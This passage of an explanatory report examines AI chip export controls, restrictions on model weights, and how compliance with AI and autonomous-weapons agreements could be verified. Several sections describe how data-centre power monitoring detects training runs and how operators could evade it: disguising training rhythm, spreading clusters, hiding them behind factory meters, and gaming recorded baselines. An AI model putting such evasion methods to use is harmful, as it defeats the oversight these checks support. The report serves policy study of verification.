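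### Has China lost time?

Amodei calls the chip controls "a major contributor" to America's overall lead in AI. He runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a stake in the question, but some Chinese developers have said similar things. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Buyers' actions are better evidence than executives' statements. Reuters found that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad in November, before Washington could tighten the rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has acknowledged that people smuggle computers containing its chips into China. Companies would not go to this much trouble for chips they could easily replace.

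How long the controls have delayed Chinese developers is far less certain. Gupta and Reddie point out that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were excellent models when they appeared, although their developers had trained them on chips that complied with the rules. The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the leading American models by some months. The controls may have caused that gap, or it might have existed anyway. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but gives no basis for the claim. If the report is right, today's gap is better evidence of how well the controls are enforced than of what a complete ban would do.

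The controls have probably made frontier training in China more expensive and delayed it by months. They have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which could eventually end US control over the chip supply.

### Do chip controls slow an army?

An army can run useful targeting software on chips that these rules do not cover. Based on Gupta and Reddie's comparison with the H200, the Jetson Orin module in many Ukrainian drones has a TPP of roughly 1,100, well below the 4,800 threshold for the main chip control. Training is no obstacle either. A data centre with 760 H200s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, but it could train the 20-cent target detector described earlier in about a second.

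The United States and its allies have banned sales of almost all such electronics to Russia since 2022, whatever their performance. Investigators still found Jetson modules in a Russian drone and cruise missile this year. The modules have many civilian uses, and thousands of dealers sell them. The ban probably makes each module more expensive and deliveries less reliable. That may matter for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars but matter very little for a cruise missile.

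The case for chip controls is about military work done away from the fighting. A military staff can use a large model to compare plans, sort intelligence and write software, while engineers use big computers to simulate aircraft and warheads. Advanced chips in a data centre might therefore help improve a drone that contains none. The bureau justified the limits in its November rule partly by the danger that advanced models would help develop weapons of mass destruction and "advanced conventional weapons". Amodei's imagined data centre of geniuses supports the same case, because a country's chips would determine how many of these geniuses it could put to work on weapons.

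Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers estimated that human planners would need 48 hours, but speed doesn't show whether the assessments were good. Military research has used computer simulation for longer. In April 2021 the United States blacklisted Phytium, a Chinese chip designer and known military supplier whose products ran in a supercomputer used for research on hypersonic missiles. TSMC, the world's best chip manufacturer, then stopped taking Phytium's orders.

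An army needs few chips compared with an AI company. The Wall Street Journal found in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite having been on an American blacklist since 1997. When chips are scarce, a government can also give its armed forces priority over uses such as video apps. Export controls could therefore cut China's supply to a tenth of the chips it wants and still leave its army with all it can use.

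Chip controls therefore affect an army mostly through the quality of the frontier models its country can build. If those models only speed up staff work, delaying them by some months will change little on the battlefield. If they begin to do most weapons research, as Amodei expects, the same delay could be very valuable. In either case, chip controls would not keep target-recognition software out of cheap drones.

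### Controlling the models themselves

A government could also restrict the models directly, as the diffusion rule tried to do. It created an export list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights to any country would have required a licence, and officials would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some weights produced abroad and included a warning to American cloud companies to look out for foreign customers who trained a model through a US subsidiary (Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*).

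Open-weight models were exempt. A closed model is scarce only until a rival matches it or someone steals it, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The control would mostly have limited where American companies could install their own models, but it never did so, and the bureau deleted the entry in November 2026.

By then Commerce had found a quicker method. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The diffusion rule had a published threshold and a public comment period, so companies could see in advance which models it would cover, whereas the June order was aimed at one company. The order showed that export law can take a model away from users very quickly when the developer runs it on its own servers. But the method is blunt, because a company that serves the public cannot easily tell where every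 user comes from, and a restriction on foreigners can become a restriction on everyone. Paying customers lost access for 19 days, and there is no public evidence that the order hindered a foreign army or a criminal.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would go through a simpler procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's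 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the exemption for foreign users fits that aim badly. Someone planning an attack wants a model's answers and has little use for its weights. The draft seems better suited to keeping valuable technology, and the companies that own it, under Chinese control. An earlier addition to China's control list had that effect. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say over the sale. The sale did not close until January 2026.

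## How could compliance be checked?

Officials can enforce export controls by stopping shipments before they leave the country, but treaty inspectors have to find out what another government is doing with machines it already owns, often in places it would rather keep closed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort.

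### Finding a training run

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity for months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two jobs, checking that declared data centres are used as their owners report and checking that nobody is concealing others.

The simplest method for declared sites is available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras so that no chips can be removed unnoticed. It favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites.

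The same chips can train a model or run it for customers, so counting them does not show which they are doing. Electricity use gives a clue. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly. Running a model for customers doesn't produce this pattern, because their requests arrive irregularly.

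Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. A meter outside the operator's control, taking at least two readings a second, detected 96% or more of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute observation. A day has 288 of these observations, so a data centre doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors judged each observation separately. Inspectors would need to combine the readings over a day or more.

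An operator can disguise the regular beat of training by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267%, so cheating would take roughly two to four times as many chips, or as much time.

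The method detects a rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Nobody has yet tested the facility-level method on a real data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

A sensor closer to the chip works better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a real chip and trained a program on it to recognize permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the "permitted" pattern, the program can later miss the same cheating. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording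 very closely.

Baker and colleagues want several independent checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Besides power sensors, they propose security features inside the chips, devices that record the data moving between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments could start whistleblower programmes soon, but nobody knows how well they would work where staff are loyal or frightened. The technical checks still need years of research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, gives only a schematic design for a jointly trusted device that would record everything entering and leaving a group of chips. Harack and colleagues think that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work.

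### Hidden clusters on the electricity grid

None of these sensors help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that performing 10^27 operations within two years would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 32 megawatts. Satellites can easily spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, so a cheat would prefer to spread the chips over hundreds of small sites.

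Parshall's smallest case is a cluster of 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With its cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far more electricity when they are open than when they are closed. In one sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had a load nearly as steady as a cluster's. An electricity company could use this difference to give inspectors a short list of addresses.

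A violator's best way to hide a computing cluster is to put it behind the electricity meter of a factory that uses several times as much power as the cluster. Inspectors would then have to visit many factories that have no hidden cluster. Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network would require about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors already make, some 30,000 a year.

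There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as Parshall's small cluster. The electricity company cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the total on its customers' meters. A similar reduction might not be enough for AI. At 40% of their top speed, 50 of the small clusters could together perform 10^25 operations in a year, before counting the extra work of coordinating them. If a fifth of the 4,000 sites had survived and held chips, they could have trained several large models. Parshall also leaves out clusters with their own generators.

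Some proposals would avoid the problem by switching the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that until the technology matures, states would probably need either to monitor chips continuously on site or to leave them idle. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that inspectors from rival states could confirm that the chips had no power. But everyone would lose the income and services those chips provide, so governments would probably agree only after a serious scare.

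Even perfect monitoring of data centres would miss the training of the 20-cent target detector.

### What neutron readings settled

Fujimoto and Benz, who have proposed compute limits for armed forces alone, use a case from nuclear arms control to explain what AI lacks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Because warheads give off neutrons, inspectors could identify a missile by holding a detector near it, without opening it or learning how the warheads worked.

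Both sides could repeat the measurement and agree on what it meant. No measurement of an AI model can show in advance whether it will escalate a crisis or mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Researchers have made some progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

The comparison is less discouraging for training runs, because a data centre's power use, like the neutrons, is a physical by-product that is hard for the owner to suppress. A drone's autonomy has no such by-product, and the quadcopter with two modes looks the same in both. A digital fingerprint could show which software the quadcopter contains, but not how that software will behave in fog, and the army could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

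### Proof that a person ordered the attack

The physicist Jürgen Altmann considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would check afterwards instead, with a scheme that first appeared in Gubrud and Altmann (2013), *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The drone separately records when it fired.
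2. A program turns each record into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The army keeps the records. An international organisation collects only the codes.
4. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks and recalculates the codes. If they match, nobody has altered the records since the attack.

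A drone that destroys itself when it attacks would first send its data to the control station. The scheme would be cheap, because armies already record most remote attacks.

Its main weakness is that the army could stage the video or fail to record the attack at all. A matching code proves only that nobody changed the record later. Inspectors would need witnesses, wreckage or other clues to know which records to ask for. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more separate groups of drones than an army could have operators for. A genuine recording of an operator approving a target after two seconds would also pass the check, although few people would call that meaningful control.

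The scheme also fits a stricter treaty than the one under discussion, because it checks that a person chose each target. The elements adopted in Geneva in September would let an army send a munition to look for any radar truck in a valley, so there would be no record of a person choosing the truck. The army could instead seal the commander's instructions before launch, including the target profile, the area and the time limit. If a munition with a two-hour limit hit a bus in the third hour, the army's own record would prove a breach. This version would also work when an enemy jams the radio, whereas Altmann's requires a working link at the moment of attack. The sealed record would not show whether the commander had good reason to think there were no buses in the valley.

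### Tests, visible limits and wreckage

A government could also demonstrate a weapon to foreign observers. On a test range, the weapon might fly over a row of parked buses without attacking them and end its mission after two hours. This would be decent evidence that the weapon can stay within its limits, but weak evidence that it always does. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Regulators took years to catch the company, even though they could buy the cars. Observers would also need a standard for passing the weapon, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that no binding standards govern how armies validate military AI.

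Weapons tests may reveal that an army is breaking the rules. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This is plausible for a swarm of hundreds of drones in peacetime, but much less so for cheap quadcopters in wartime, when armies can test them in combat.

Limits on visible features would be the easiest to check. If states banned every armed vehicle without a crew, inspectors could look for bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban would have been best, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up. Harack and colleagues discuss a narrower rule, which would limit a drone's computing power or memory so that it could not operate fully autonomously. The Harpy used 1980s electronics to find radars, so a limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude most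 modern navigation.

Another possibility is to build the drone so that its onboard computer cannot fire the weapon. A computer elsewhere could still send the command to fire in place of a person, but the drone would at least depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware, though, and almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it. Armies therefore resist such inspections even when they intend to obey the rules.

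They object less to exchanging basic facts. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, governments share photographs of their main weapons and figures such as the calibre of a tank's gun. Altmann would extend this to remotely operated weapons and add visits to bases and exercises, where visitors could see how many drones an army has and how many operators it trains. Having 10,000 armed drones but only 50 operators would suggest that the army might use many of the drones without human control.

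The remaining option is to investigate after an incident. Investigators could read the code in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted, but makers of future drones may encrypt theirs. Harack and colleagues suggest chips that would let an inspector confirm which model a drone contained, perhaps even from wreckage, without exposing the model itself. No such chip is known to exist, and they guess that developing one would take several years. A treaty could also require an army to hand over its attack records after a suspicious strike, and treat refusal as a breach. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, which is a good argument for such a duty but also suggests that governments would strongly resist it.

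### Why biological inspections failed

A biological weapons inspector has the opposite difficulty, because there is plenty to see and almost all of it has a peaceful purpose. The fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but microbes multiply, so the contents of a freezer don't show what a laboratory could produce next month. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on inspections: the work involves private companies as well as governments, the necessary skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses.

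Governments came closest to agreeing on inspections in 2001, when they had a draft protocol after six years of negotiation. It would have required them to declare biodefence sites, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection, and could have investigated if one member accused another. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and trade secrets.

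The American argument was partly right, since a cheating government could leave a secret laboratory off the list. But regular visits would have made it riskier to hide weapons work in a declared plant, which offers convenient cover. Iraq's case suggests that determined inspectors can expose a hidden programme. In 1995 UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspections that no other government would agree to.

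Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 whose topics included verification. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on a new body for scientific advice. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, scheduled a meeting for August 2026 on how to design one. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. Such a system might detect unusual patterns in trade or research, but governments would still have to provide the data and let inspectors visit suspicious sites.

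Using AI to design a virus leaves little extra for an inspector to find, because the design is a small file. Checking whether DNA suppliers screen their orders is much easier, because inspectors can test them with fake orders and don't need access to a secret laboratory.

### Bans without inspectors

Strict verification may not be necessary. Gubrud and Altmann point out that armies regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures at all, such as those on blinding lasers and on "dumdum" bullets, which expand inside the body. The wider record is mixed:

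| Ban | Formal checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dumdum bullets, 1899 | None | Armies have mostly complied |
| Use of poison gas, 1925 | None | Little battlefield use in Europe in the Second World War, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Iraq used it against Iran |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None | The Soviet Union joined, then ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | States destroyed the stockpiles they declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
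| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | The ban has largely held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Governments' reports, and monitoring by campaigners | Use and trade fell sharply, but several members have left |

The bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers are the weakest precedents for rules on autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little by accepting them, because ordinary bullets stop soldiers well enough and lasers that dazzle people temporarily are still legal. They would give up much more if autonomous drones were banned.

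Fear of retaliation can deter the use of poison gas, but only when the opponent is thought able to retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but did not use them in battle, partly because German officials believed that the Allies had them too. Italy and Iraq used gas against opponents who could not respond with gas of their own. Russia and Ukraine could each credibly threaten to retaliate if the other broke a rule on autonomous drones, but each would first have to know that the other had broken it.

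Stigma works best when outsiders can see the violation. Campaigners can monitor the landmine ban because mines stay in the ground and injure people for years. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The programme is the strongest evidence against relying on stigma, because few weapons are more widely despised than biological ones. Inspections also have limits. They did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons, although international investigators later identified the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks.

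The argument for accepting a ban without strict checks is stronger now because governments have almost stopped agreeing to inspections. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could be about as manageable as nuclear verification was. That preparation would do little to make drones easier to check. If states refuse any ban on autonomous weapons until they can verify it fully, they will probably never have one.

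An unverified ban could still influence what armies buy and what companies export, but it would be least reliable in a long war between evenly matched opponents. Altmann warns that even honest governments may secretly keep a banned weapon if they suspect their rivals of doing so.
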